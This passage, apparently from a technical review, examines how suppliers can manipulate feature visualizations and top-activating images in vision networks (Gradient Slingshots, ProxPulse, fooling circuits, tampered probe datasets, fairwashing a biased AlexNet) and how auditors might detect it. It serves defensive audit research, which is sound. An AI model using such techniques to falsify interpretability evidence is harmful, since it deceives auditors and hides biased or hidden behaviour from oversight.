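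The auditor can't read that threshold directly from the unit's activation, because the threshold applies to the added filter. It would be sensible to run a set of photographs through the network, note the range of activations they produce, and stop the search well inside that range, since some suppliers may set the threshold below the top of it. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues based the threshold on the 99th percentile of the photographs' activations instead of the maximum, because some photographs activated a unit more strongly than its visualization did.

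They mention stopping the search early as a possible defence against silent units but did not test it, and they expect that a supplier who knew about it could easily get around it. Stopping at an ordinary level of activation may also leave an image that still looks mostly like noise, and the auditor might not be able to tell what it shows. Starting from a weakly activating photograph and stopping when its activation reaches that of a strongly activating one could help with that, though nobody has published a test of this combination either.

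Stopping early does nothing against a fooling circuit when the search starts from noise, because the classifier recognizes synthetic images from the earliest stages and the false unit then controls the search. There is also no reason to expect early stopping to work against Gradient Slingshots, which can take effect without unusually high activations.

### Side effects of Gradient Slingshots

If every rerun gives the same false picture, the auditor has to look for traces of manipulation elsewhere in the network's behaviour. Bareeva and colleagues measured several such traces. Manipulating the wolf spider unit reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.13 to 75.13 percent, or about 500 more mistakes on 50,000 test photographs. The unit still separated wolf spiders from everything else almost perfectly. In ViT-L/32, accuracy fell from 76.97 to 76.06 percent.

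A supplier had to give up roughly one percentage point of accuracy to produce the false picture, but had no reason to give up much more. Bareeva and colleagues made a series of altered ResNet-50s that struck different balances between showing the false picture and keeping the original behaviour. At 75.77 percent accuracy, the similarity to the Dalmatian photograph was still 0.53, the same as in the original network. At 75.13 percent it was 0.69, and at 71.52 percent it was only slightly higher, at 0.72.

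An auditor who had the original network could see a one-point loss of accuracy. The accuracy of ResNet-50's public weights is known, so it would be easy to catch a supplier who falsely claimed to be using them unchanged. But if the supplier had trained the network privately, they could report 75.13 percent as its accuracy, and the auditor would have no original to compare it with.

Cruder attacks leave more evidence, such as a larger drop in accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues also tried ProxPulse, a fine-tuning attack by Nanfack and colleagues, on the same unit. Accuracy fell to 69.03 percent with one setting and 58.51 percent with another, and neither version produced a recognizable Dalmatian. Bareeva and colleagues developed the competing method, however, and may not have found the best settings for ProxPulse.

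The size of the network matters too. Bareeva and colleagues attacked 16 networks of four depths and four widths, all trained on the same small photographs, and tried to make the cat unit's visualization show a fish. The small networks lost far more accuracy than the wide ones. The false pictures also matched the target less closely in narrow networks. An earlier version of the paper gives the average squared difference from the target as 0.113 in the narrowest of the shallow networks and 0.025 in one eight times as wide. Depth made no consistent difference. An auditor is therefore more likely to notice this attack in a small network, but the networks most worth auditing tend to be large.

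Pictures of other units show almost no sign of the manipulation. For nine of the ten units that Bareeva and colleagues checked in ResNet-50, the average similarity to the reference picture changed by 0.03 or less. For the tenth, the hammerhead shark unit, it fell from 0.95 to 0.82. The ten units represent the first ten ImageNet classes, which are all fish and birds. The comparison did not include units for other spiders or for Dalmatians, which might have changed more because they probably share more features with the altered unit or its false picture.

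Manipulating the CLIP weapon detector left the two small traces mentioned earlier. The share of other weapons it recognized dropped from 99.30 to 98.04 percent, so it missed almost three times as many as before. The altered direction's score for penguins rose from 0.50 to 0.62, but this was measured on only 40 penguin photographs. With so few, chance alone typically moves a score near 0.50 by about 0.05, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

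Neither 98.04 percent nor 0.62 looks alarming on its own. Many unmanipulated directions are probably weakly associated with some unrelated kind of object. The penguin score is more useful when the auditor considers it alongside the picture. A direction that detected penguins should score close to 1 on them, but this one scores only slightly above chance.

### The shape of the search path

An auditor who reruns a visualization usually keeps only the final image and discards the optimization path that led to it. That path might contain evidence of manipulation. Geirhos and colleagues describe a way to measure such paths, which they designed to test whether people find a unit easier to interpret when the path to its visualization is straight.

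Geirhos and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients at consecutive steps. An angle of zero means the search is going straight. In the two-pixel example, the first three gradients were (4, 4), (2, 0) and (1, 0), so the search turned by 45 degrees after its first step and then went straight. They calculated these angles for 84 units in Inception-V1. For each unit, they ran a 512-step search from each of the 20 photographs that activated it most strongly, then averaged the angles over the 20 searches.

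They compared the results with an earlier experiment in which people used visualizations to tell strongly activating photographs from weakly activating ones. Units with smaller angles at the start of the search tended to be easier for people. The correlation was a moderate −0.36, and it weakened when the researchers included later steps. They also measured how far each search strayed from a straight line between its first and last image, and found no relation to the human scores (correlation 0.02). They describe the evidence as preliminary.

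All these units were unmanipulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether angles can reveal an attack. They might, because a silent unit adds a new gradient when it switches on, which should make the search turn. For example, if the original unit's gradient is (1, 0) and the silent unit adds (1, 3), the total becomes (2, 3) and the search turns by about 56 degrees in one step. A sharp turn just as the activation leaves the natural range would fit well with a silent unit switching on. A fooling circuit would cause no such turn in a search that starts from noise, because the classifier's output stays at 0. If the search starts from a photograph, there could be a turn when the output switches.

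Gradient Slingshots might affect the search paths in the opposite way. Since searches from 100 different starts all end at similar pictures, their paths may be unusually straight or unusually alike. Nobody appears to have measured this. Measuring it would require turning off the random transformations, because they change the gradient from step to step even in an unmanipulated unit.

The main obstacle is the lack of a baseline. Ordinary units differ in how much their search paths bend, which is why Geirhos and colleagues could look for a correlation. Before an auditor could treat a 56-degree turn as suspicious, someone would have to measure how often unmanipulated units produce one, and in which networks. Without that false positive rate, an odd path is at most a reason to examine the unit by other means.

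## Comparing the visualization with the images that activate the unit most

Every rerun of the visualization still searches through synthetic images, where the fooling circuit and Gradient Slingshots change the network's behaviour. An auditor can avoid synthetic images by finding the photographs that activate the unit most. If those photographs show spiders and the visualization shows a Dalmatian, at least one of the two is misleading.

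The comparison worked in both tests that Bareeva and colleagues ran against their own attack. It can fail when the supplier changes the ranking of the photographs, either by retraining the network or by tampering with the probe dataset.

### Making the comparison

The auditor collects the 100 or so photographs in a probe dataset that activate the unit most. One person writes down what these photographs have in common, and another, who hasn't seen them, describes the visualization. If the two descriptions disagree, the auditor flags the unit. Using two people is sensible because someone who has just looked at 100 photographs of spiders may well see legs in an ambiguous visualization.

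Marking where in each photograph the unit responds also helps. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a small study in which participants looked at five top-activating images for each of two units and named what each unit responded to. The images came from a collection of bird photographs, and marks on each one showed where the activation was low, medium or high. One unit responded to leafless branches and the other to water, but without the marks a participant could easily have answered "birds" for both.

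The study began with 21 participants, and the researchers discarded answers that were missing or very vague. Sessions averaged 25 minutes, including a second task in which participants predicted activations. At that pace, one person would need more than 100 hours for a layer of 512 units. Auditors of large networks will therefore have to check a sample of units or use a program to write the descriptions.

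### The test on Gradient Slingshots

Bareeva and colleagues expected their attack to have little effect on which photographs activate a unit most, because it is designed to preserve activations on ordinary images. They checked the wolf spider unit in ResNet-50 and the assault-rifle direction in CLIP. For both, the nine photographs with the highest activations showed much the same subjects before and after the manipulation.

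They also compared the top 100 photographs before and after, using the Jaccard coefficient. This is the number of photographs that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. If two lists of 100 share s photographs, the coefficient is

J = s / (200 − s), so s = 200J / (1 + J)

For the assault-rifle direction, J was 0.84, so the lists shared about 91 photographs. For the wolf spider unit, J was 0.56, or about 72 shared photographs. Two random lists of 100 from a collection of 50,000 would usually share none.

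The lower figure for the spider unit is probably less serious than it looks. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs of each class, so at least half of the unit's top 100 must have other labels. The activations for that half may be close together, in which case a small change could replace many of the photographs without changing what the unit detects.

The false target appeared in the top 100 in one of the two cases. None of the 40 gentoo penguin photographs in the CLIP test reached the top 100, but a Dalmatian ranked first for the wolf spider unit. It was the only Dalmatian in that unit's top 100. An auditor who kept only the top photograph would have seen a Dalmatian next to a visualization with Dalmatian fur and wrongly concluded that the two matched.

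In tests on other networks, the attack sometimes substantially changed which nine photographs activated the unit most. Bareeva and colleagues found that a broader sample from the top of the ranking often still recovered the original concept, so an auditor should look at many more than nine.

### Judging a unit without the original network

The overlap figures show that the photographs are a fairly stable reference, but calculating the overlap requires the original network. An auditor without that network has one list of photographs and one visualization, and has to judge whether they show the same thing.

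CLIP, a model that can score how well an image matches a sentence, can help with that judgement. Bareeva and colleagues used it to measure whether their visualizations matched the true labels of the wolf spider unit and, in separate manipulations, the units for the first ten ImageNet classes. The average scores for these 11 units ranged from 0.27 to 0.32 before manipulation and from 0.19 to 0.26 afterwards.

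These scores measured the success of the attack, but an auditor could also use them to detect manipulation. The auditor would describe the photographs in a short sentence and flag the unit if the visualization matched that description poorly. A cut-off between 0.26 and 0.27 would have separated all 11 averages for manipulated visualizations from the originals.

That cut-off would not work everywhere. In a smaller network, the unmanipulated unit for gondolas scored only 0.25, so the auditor would have flagged it by mistake. Individual visualizations also varied by 0.01 or 0.02 around their average, which is more than the gap between the two groups. All of these units were output units with known labels. Units in the middle of a network often respond to textures or parts of objects, which a short sentence may describe badly.

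Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that their detection method relies on labelled test data and may work less well when the photographs differ from those the network was trained on. They tested it in detail on two units, and only against their own attack. The results don't show how often it would flag an unmanipulated network.

### Networks that change which photographs come first

A supplier can also leave the visualization alone and change which photographs activate the unit most. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, did this by retraining AlexNet, an early image classifier. One version removed a unit's usual photographs from the top of its ranking, and the other raised a chosen set of photographs to the top.

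Removing the photographs from a single unit's top ranks lowered accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. This is weak evidence on its own, because switching that unit off would have lowered accuracy by just 0.2 points. The more demanding test covered all the units in AlexNet's fifth layer at once, a layer the network needs. For the units shown in the paper, other images, usually of different subjects, replaced nearly all of the top five photographs. Accuracy fell by less than half a point, to 56.2 percent.

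In the second version, the researchers chose goldfish as the decoy. Many units in the fifth layer then had several goldfish among their top ten photographs, and some had only goldfish. Accuracy was 56.3 percent. The attacks worked less well on early layers, perhaps because those layers detect edges and colours that the rest of the network depends on.

The visualizations barely changed. One unit's visualization still suggested cats, although most of its top photographs now showed goldfish. Comparing the two would flag this unit, but a mismatch doesn't show which one the supplier has altered. An auditor who assumed that photographs are always more reliable would draw the wrong conclusion here.

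The altered unit does respond more strongly to the goldfish than to anything else, so in that sense they are genuine. A supplier can't change a ranking without changing the unit's behaviour on at least some photographs. But the goldfish are misleading because the rest of the ranking changed little. Nanfack and colleagues measured the change with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of images before and after the attack. Tau is 1 if all pairs keep their order, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. It averaged 0.654 for the goldfish attack, so about 83 percent of pairs kept their order.

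An auditor can take advantage of this by looking further down the ranking. In a collection of 50,000 photographs, those ranked between 500th and 1,000th are still in the top two percent, and a decoy class of 50 photographs is too small to fill those places. Removing the class that dominates the top and ranking the rest again could also work. Nobody appears to have tested either idea against this attack. The researchers noticed that images sharing some traits with goldfish also rose in the rankings, so removing only the goldfish might not be enough.

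The comparison works less well against a subtler version of the attack, which the paper calls fairwashing, where the supplier of a biased network wants its units to look fair. The researchers selected 200 units in AlexNet's second-to-last layer whose descriptions related to people, and retrained the network so that photographs of men and women activated them more equally. In one unit's top 30 photographs, the ratio of the less common gender to the more common one almost doubled.

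The network itself remained about as biased as before. The gender gap in how often it recognized baseball players narrowed only from 76.92 to 73.07 percentage points, and the gaps for bridegrooms and scuba divers did not change. Accuracy rose from 56.45 to 56.56 percent.

An auditor comparing descriptions would probably miss this change in the ratio of men to women, because the photographs show people both before and after it, and a synthetic picture made of fragments of faces and clothing is unlikely to reveal it. Measuring the network's decisions separately for each group would reveal the bias directly if the auditor had photographs with the right labels, but the researchers assume that the auditor does not.

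### Changing both kinds of picture at once

The comparison works only if the supplier has left at least one of the two intact, the visualization or the images that activate the unit most. ProxPulse, the fine-tuning attack that performed poorly in Bareeva and colleagues' test on the wolf spider unit, changes both. Nanfack and colleagues designed it to make a unit respond strongly to a chosen image and to everything close to it. The chosen image and others like it then rank higher among the photographs that activate the unit, and the search for a synthetic image that activates it strongly may also end up near them.

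The ProxPulse attack targeted every unit in a layer at once. The table compares the results with those of the earlier attacks on photographs. Before any attack, AlexNet's accuracy was 56.52 percent and ResNet-50's was 80.3 percent.

| Attack | Altered layer | Accuracy afterwards (%) | Kendall's tau | Pairs of images that kept their order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual photographs removed from the top | AlexNet, layer 5 | 56.2 | 0.530 | 77% |
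| Goldfish raised to the top | AlexNet, layer 5 | 56.3 | 0.654 | 83% |
| ProxPulse | AlexNet, layer 5 | 56.0 | 0.746 | 87% |
| ProxPulse | AlexNet, layer 4 | 55.7 | −0.276 | 36% |
| ProxPulse | ResNet-50, an early layer | 79.62 | −0.377 | 31% |

The result for AlexNet's fifth layer is the most worrying for an auditor, because the units still ranked most pairs of images in the same order, yet their top photographs and visualizations changed completely. In the other two layers, the order of most pairs reversed, so the new pictures may partly reflect a real change in what the units detect. These layers are therefore a less clear case of manipulation by the definition used here, even though the network's accuracy hardly changed.

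ProxPulse reduced accuracy even less in larger networks. DenseNet-201's accuracy fell from 76.9 to 76.52 percent, and ResNet-152's fell from 82.284 to 82.27 percent. In the 2026 journal version, Nanfack and colleagues report a loss below one percent.

None of these experiments measured whether the new visualization agreed with the new photographs. The researchers report that both changed, and that the visualizations shared some features with the chosen images, such as colours and textures. An auditor who found the two similar enough would not flag the unit. But an auditor might also fail to connect a textured pattern with a photograph of a city, and so flag it.

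The attack also left a more obvious trace, because almost every unit in an altered layer ended up with nearly the same visualization. On a scale where 1 means that two pictures have the same content, the visualizations in AlexNet's fifth layer had an average similarity of 0.983 after ProxPulse and 0.911 after the goldfish attack. Most units also shared the same top photographs. As with silent units, a supplier who altered only one unit wouldn't leave this trace.

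### Two very different costs for ProxPulse

Nanfack and colleagues measured a loss of 0.68 percentage points in ResNet-50, much smaller than the losses of 7 and 18 points that Bareeva and colleagues reported, but the two groups had set the attack different tasks.

| | Nanfack and colleagues | Bareeva and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altered units | Every unit in an early layer | The output unit for wolf spiders |
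| Accuracy before (%) | 80.3 | 76.13 |
| Accuracy after (%) | 79.62 | 69.03 or 58.51, depending on the setting |
| Effect on the visualizations | They changed and became much more alike | No recognizable Dalmatian |

Each output unit represents one of the network's possible answers. If the "wolf spider" unit is trained to respond strongly to a Dalmatian, the network becomes more likely to classify the Dalmatian as a wolf spider, which directly conflicts with keeping its answers correct. When the change is made in an early layer, dozens of later layers can adapt to it. This probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of unit, although nobody has tested them under otherwise equal conditions.

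The groups also measured success differently. Bareeva and colleagues wanted a particular photograph to appear while the unit kept its original function, and the altered spider unit still separated wolf spiders from other images almost perfectly. Nanfack and colleagues mainly wanted the pictures to change without a loss of accuracy, and in ResNet-50 the units' behaviour changed a great deal. They haven't shown that ProxPulse can hide what a single output unit does with little harm to the network, nor have Bareeva and colleagues shown that it fails in hidden layers, where an auditor has no label to check the pictures against.

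### Corrupted probe datasets

A supplier can change the top-activating images without changing the network, by tampering with the photographs. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) describes a scenario in which an auditor looks for units that respond to particular skin colours. The auditor can't collect suitable photographs for every task and relies on those supplied by the developer, who has a reason to alter them because the network is biased.

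The researchers tested two programs that describe units automatically. Network Dissection uses a fixed list of concepts and a set of photographs in which every pixel has labels such as "bus" or "red". It chooses the concept whose labelled area overlaps most with the area where the unit responds strongly. MILAN writes a short phrase describing the parts of the top-activating images that activate the unit.

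They first added random noise to all the photographs. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and people could not see the difference. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a network trained to recognize scenes, the noise changed MILAN's descriptions of about 29 percent of the units and Network Dissection's labels for about 6 percent. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the figures rose to about 42 and 18 percent.

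Some of the changes in MILAN's descriptions may have been harmless rewording. The researchers scored the similarity of the old and new phrases and counted a unit as changed if the score fell below a cut-off. They compared 500 pairs by hand and set the cut-off where the number of real changes missed equalled the number wrongly flagged. Network Dissection chooses from a fixed list, so it can't reword anything, which may partly explain why its results were more stable.

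Deliberate changes were far more effective than random noise. Srivastava and colleagues altered fewer than 10 percent of the photographs, by at most four brightness steps per pixel, and changed Network Dissection's labels for more than 95 percent of the units they tested in the higher layers of VGG16 and ResNet-50. Making a unit appear to detect one particular thing was harder, and worked for 32 to 57 percent of units in those layers even with changes of up to six steps. Labels for colours and textures were harder to change than labels for objects and scenes.

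In one example, altering photographs made a unit that responded to buses appear to respond to beds. Producing this result with MILAN required altering 800 of 36,500 photographs, or about 2 percent. The altered photographs of beds activated the unit strongly and moved to the top of its ranking, so they would also have misled a person looking at them. In all the tests with this unit, the network's accuracy on the altered collection fell by less than two percentage points, too little to reveal the tampering.

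The remedy is simple if the auditor can collect other photographs independently, because the supplier can't tamper with those. If the supplier says the photographs come from a public dataset, the auditor can download the originals and check that the files are identical. The auditor can also run both sets of photographs through the network. If a unit appears to detect beds in the supplier's photographs but buses in the auditor's, the auditor should examine the supplier's files more closely.

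An auditor who uses independent photographs can still be misled if the supplier has changed the network itself. Nanfack and colleagues attacked AlexNet using its training images, but the false rankings also appeared on validation images that the attack had not used. An auditor's own photographs would probably have given the same false impression. The photographs also have to include whatever the supplier might be hiding, because an auditor can't discover that a unit detects rifles from a collection that contains none.

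### False alarms

Unmanipulated units can fail the comparison too, because their visualizations are often hard to interpret. Several experiments have measured how much people learn from them. In the largest early experiment, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues recruited 323 people online (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021). Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and judged which copy activated a unit more strongly. Some first saw nine pictures showing what the unit responds to.

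People who had seen synthetic visualizations chose correctly 68 percent of the time, according to the paper's summary (67 percent in its results section). People who had seen no pictures were right 60 percent of the time, and guessing would have given 50 percent. Accuracy was 67 percent with top-activating photographs and about the same with a mixture of photographs and synthetic visualizations, so seeing both kinds together gave no measurable benefit.

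Participants who had seen synthetic pictures also agreed less with one another than those who had seen photographs. They scored 0.14, compared with 0.33, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that two auditors could easily describe the same visualization differently, and so disagree about whether it matches the photographs.

In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, participants judged which of two different photographs activates a unit more, and example photographs helped them more than synthetic pictures did. Geirhos and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that photographs are easier to interpret. This claim is a little too strong for the later study, because photographs and synthetic pictures worked equally well in its main experiment. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*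 (2023) sums up the early work more cautiously, as showing that synthetic pictures help but no more than photographs do.

Newer studies have mostly used the same kinds of task to compare visualization methods. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which introduced MACO, repeated the covered-square task with 191 people and units from the output layer. *VITAL* (2025) used that task to compare a new method with older ones. These experiments can show which pictures people find most useful, but participants don't have to decide whether a visualization and a set of photographs belong to the same unit.

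The older matching task may also overstate how well people understand a unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which participants see photographs that activate a unit strongly and others that barely activate it, then choose which of two new photographs fits the unit. The weakly activating photographs all suggest corn, so participants can rule out the new photograph of corn and answer correctly without knowing what the unit detects. Elimination isn't enough for an auditor, who has to describe the unit.

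Even a low rate of false alarms would produce many of them in a large network. Suppose a supplier has manipulated one of 2,000 units, and 5 percent of the others have visualizations that don't seem to match their photographs. The auditor would flag about 100 unmanipulated units along with the manipulated one. Nobody appears to have measured the real rate, which probably varies between layers. In the 2021 experiment, people did well on a few units but were close to guessing on many others.

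The auditor can narrow down the flagged units by testing them on new photographs of whatever the visualization shows. GoogLeNet's unit 55 responds to both cats and cars, so if its visualization shows a cat, photographs of cats should activate it strongly, and the mismatch can be explained without manipulation. The altered assault-rifle direction would fail this test because it has a low score for penguins. The test is less useful when the visualization shows a pattern that nobody can name, and it can't detect the goldfish attack, because the altered units do respond to goldfish.

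## Tracing how the network processes the visualization

An auditor with the weights can follow an image through every layer of the network. If a visualization shows what a unit responds to in photographs, it should activate many of the same earlier units as those photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues measure this overlap with a path-similarity check. They got the idea from their own fooling circuit, which processes visualizations and photographs along separate routes.

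### Measuring path similarity

The auditor runs two images through the network and records every activation in every layer. In each layer, the auditor ranks the activations for each image from highest to lowest and calculates how well the two rankings agree. Spearman's rank correlation, r, is 1 if the rankings are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n activations without ties, the formula is

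r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an activation's two ranks and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences.

This number is hard to judge on its own, because any two photographs have something in common, such as a blue sky. The auditor therefore needs two baselines from the same layer: the correlation between photographs of the same class (s) and between photographs of different classes (u). If v is the correlation between the visualization and photographs of its own class, the scaled score is

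(v − u) / (s − u)

A score of 1 means the visualization is as similar to cat photographs as they are to one another. A score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than a photograph of an airplane is.

The numbers in the following example are invented. The layer has only five units, and the table compares each image with the first cat photograph.

| Image | Activations of units 1 to 5 | Ranks | Σd² | r |
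| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First cat photograph | 9, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | – | – |
| Second cat photograph | 8, 6, 5, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Airplane photograph | 4, 8, 1, 6, 3 | 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 | 14 | 0.3 |
| Cat visualization | 40, 5, 31, 22, 12 | 1, 5, 2, 3, 4 | 12 | 0.4 |

The scaled score is (0.4 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3), or about 0.17. In this layer, the network processes the cat visualization and a cat photograph almost as differently as it processes the airplane and a cat photograph. The visualization's much higher activations don't affect the result, because the formula uses only their order.

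### The result in an unmanipulated network

Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on a standard Inception-V1. They chose units in the last layer because each one stands for a known class, so it is clear which photographs to compare. They picked 10 of the 1,000 classes at random, made 10 visualizations for each and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

The check requires a lot of computation. Inception-V1 has 138 layers and sublayers, and the largest produces 802,816 values for a single image. Comparing every pair of validation photographs from different classes would have taken about 1,800 years, so the researchers used a sample of the pairs. They then averaged the scores over the classes and smoothed them across neighbouring layers.

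In about the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations resembled photographs of their own class hardly more than photographs of other classes did. The similarity scores rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

Differences in the earliest layers matter little, since a good drawing of a cat can have unusual colours and edges. But scores were also low in later layers, which Geirhos and colleagues expected to respond to parts of objects. They concluded that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes photographs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one network and ten classes, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

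The position of objects may also affect the scores. The 802,816 values come from 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions, and the correlation compares them position by position. A visualization that repeats a cat's eye across the whole image will therefore differ from a photograph with two eyes near the middle, even if the same channels respond to both. Photographs also differ from one another in layout, which lowers the same-class baseline, but they rarely repeat a pattern from edge to edge.

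A reviewer asked whether the visualizations scored badly only because they were unlike the training data. To test this, the researchers recalculated both baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, on which standard networks are about 10 to 15 percent less accurate, and from NINCO, whose objects are even less familiar. If unfamiliarity were the cause, two photographs of the same NINCO class should also have produced dissimilar activations in the network.

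The two collections of photographs had much more in common with each other than the visualizations had with ordinary photographs, except in the last few layers. A moderate change in the kind of photograph therefore can't explain the low scores. But a synthetic image may be far more unusual than any photograph in either collection, and the researchers leave this open as a possible explanation.

### Using the score to look for manipulation

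A low score can't show that a supplier has manipulated a unit, because visualizations from an unmanipulated network also score close to zero in most layers. An auditor who flagged every low-scoring unit would probably flag most of an ordinary network.

A high score doesn't prove that a visualization is trustworthy either. Geirhos and colleagues call their check necessary but not sufficient, and compare it to an X-ray that shows no fracture but can't rule out other illnesses. Their example is a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. One of its units responds only to the grass, but its visualization shows realistic cows on grass. The visualization would pass the check because it activates the same units as the photographs, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

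The last third of the layers may be more useful, because genuine visualizations become more similar to their class there. If a fooling circuit makes the feather unit's visualization show a donut, the added parts affect only the end of the network, so the layers before them should process the picture as a donut. The picture's similarity to feather photographs should stay low in layers where a genuine visualization's would rise. Geirhos and colleagues don't appear to have tried this on their manipulated networks. An auditor could see the donut without measuring anything, so the similarity score would help mainly when nobody can tell what a picture shows.

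Units in the middle of a network have no class label that the auditor could use to choose photographs for comparison. The auditor would have to use the top-activating images instead, and a supplier may have changed those too.

### Making visualizations that follow more natural paths

In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) responded directly to these results with a method for making visualizations that the network processes more like photographs. They call these images prototypes. Their method adjusts pixels instead of the waves that make up the image, and it penalizes large differences between neighbouring pixels. It also starts from an image for which the network gives every class about the same probability.

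They compared prototypes for 11 classes with 100 photographs of each class, and averaged the rank correlations over all the layers of two networks.

| Compared with the average activations of the class | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On the scale from 0 to 1, these averages would give the prototypes scores of roughly 1.4 and 1.6, so the prototypes fit the class better than its own photographs did. The standard method's visualizations for mosquito nets, Alaskan malamutes and flutes did much worse, with correlations of 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31 in ResNet-18, below the average for photographs of other classes. This suggests the problem isn't limited to Inception-V1.

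The prototypes' scores are less impressive than they look, because Tagade and Rumbelow compared each image with the average activations of 100 photographs. Averaging removes the peculiarities of individual photographs, so an image with only the shared features of a class can be closer to the average than any real photograph. Geirhos and colleagues ran a different test, comparing individual images with one another.

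Tagade and Rumbelow also used path similarity to design the method. They tried 125 combinations of random scaling, rotation and shifting, and kept the one with the highest path similarity. Selecting for path similarity could have raised the score without improving the visualization. But they tuned only on the goldfish class in ResNet-18, and the prototypes also scored well for 11 other classes and in Inception-V1, so the tuning is unlikely to fully explain the high scores.

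They also tested whether prototypes can predict a network's mistakes. The prototype for academic gowns showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that ResNet-18 would recognize gowns less often on people with darker skin. Its accuracy was 72.5 percent for lighter-skinned people and 60 percent for darker-skinned people, but this gap could easily have arisen by chance because each group had only about 50 photographs. The evidence was clearer for their second prediction, that faces would make the network mistake mortarboards for gowns. Accuracy on mortarboards fell from 92.3 percent without a face to 70.5 percent with one.

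None of these tests used a manipulated network, and Tagade and Rumbelow write that they do not address fooling circuits. Natural activity in the network's ordinary layers might not help, because the circuit's classifier processes the pixels through a separate branch. The method still searches for the highest output, so it could switch on silent units.

The closest thing to an adversarial test was a contest. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with four secret triggers, everyday objects that made it give a wrong answer chosen in advance. Tagade and Rumbelow entered a modified version of Prototype Generation and identified three of the triggers (a spoon, a carrot and a chair) but mistook the fourth, a potted plant, for a Christmas tree. Two other teams found all four with different methods. The organizers had changed the network's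 behaviour but had not tried to falsify its visualizations, so the contest shows that prototypes can reveal hidden behaviour when nobody has tampered with the visualizations.

*VITAL* abandons activation maximization altogether. It takes about 50 reference photographs and records how strongly each channel responds across them. It then adjusts a synthetic image until the channels respond with a similar mixture of high and low values. If a stripe channel responds to a quarter of a zebra photograph, an image covered in stripes would be a poor match. The method ignores where the high values occur, so the stripes can be anywhere.

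An ordinary ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 percent of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, compared with 21.3 percent for the standard frequency-based method and 29.4 percent for MACO. CLIP, which was not used to make the pictures, correctly classified 66.6 percent of VITAL's and 69.1 percent of real photographs. VITAL also did better in a study with 58 people. The main experiments used five ordinary pretrained networks and no manipulated ones. They also omitted the path-similarity check, although Geirhos and colleagues had recommended it for all new methods.

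VITAL might still resist some manipulations. For an output unit, it matches the picture's activity in earlier layers to that of photographs of the labelled class, so a false peak in the unit's own output should have little influence. For a hidden unit, however, it uses the parts of photographs that activate the unit most, so a supplier who had moved goldfish to the top of the ranking would probably get a goldfish picture as well. An auditor also couldn't treat agreement between the picture and those photographs as independent evidence, since VITAL builds the picture from them.

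### Switching off the usual route

Similar activity doesn't guarantee that two images activate a unit through the same connections, as Geirhos and colleagues point out about the higher scores in the last third of Inception-V1. A more direct test is to switch off the channels that matter for photographs and see whether the visualization still activates the unit.

In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) did something similar for attribution maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly led to a decision. A common test of such a map reveals the pixels in order of importance and measures how confident the network becomes in its original answer. Zhang and McMillan produced maps by optimizing this score directly. For each photograph, they then switched off channels near the end of the network, each time choosing the one that mattered most, until confidence in the original answer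 had fallen by more than half.

When the researchers repeated the test without the channels that had supported the network's answer for the whole photograph, the optimized maps kept about 79 to 82 percent of their score. The network was reaching the same answer largely without those channels. Nobody had manipulated these networks, so optimization alone had caused this. The researchers then blocked changes that pushed activations further from their values for the original photograph, which made the maps depend on the usual channels again.

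An auditor could adapt this test to feature visualizations. Switching off the channels that respond to feathers should remove the response of the fooling circuit's feather unit to feather photographs but leave its response to the donut picture. GoogLeNet's unit 55 might also test positive, since its response to cats could survive the removal of everything related to cars. Nobody appears to have tried the test on visualizations, so its false positive rate is unknown.

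### Finding the circuit that drives a unit

The second internal check reduces the network to the parts that a unit depends on, which researchers call the unit's circuit. Unlike a fooling circuit, this circuit consists of ordinary parts of the network.

Nanfack and colleagues find circuits by pruning, or setting the less important weights to zero. To score each weight, they run training images through the network, multiply the weight by its gradient (how quickly the unit's activation changes with that weight) and drop any minus sign. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 scores 1, while a weight of 3 with a gradient of 0.1 scores only 0.3. They average the scores within each small filter, rank the filters and keep a chosen share of them. A diagram then shows the most important channels in each layer leading up to the unit, each with its own visualization.

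The first test used AlexNet, after ProxPulse had changed the visualizations and top-activating images of the units in its fifth layer. The diagram for unit 37 kept at least half of the original channels in each earlier layer, and most of those still had similar visualizations. For ten randomly chosen units, the filter rankings before and after the attack were also strongly correlated.

This suggests a check that doesn't require the original network. An auditor can compare a unit's visualization with those of the channels that feed it, and investigate if the channels show parts of something else. The mismatch was not entirely clear in this case, because the visualization of at least one channel in the third layer had also become similar to unit 37's false one.

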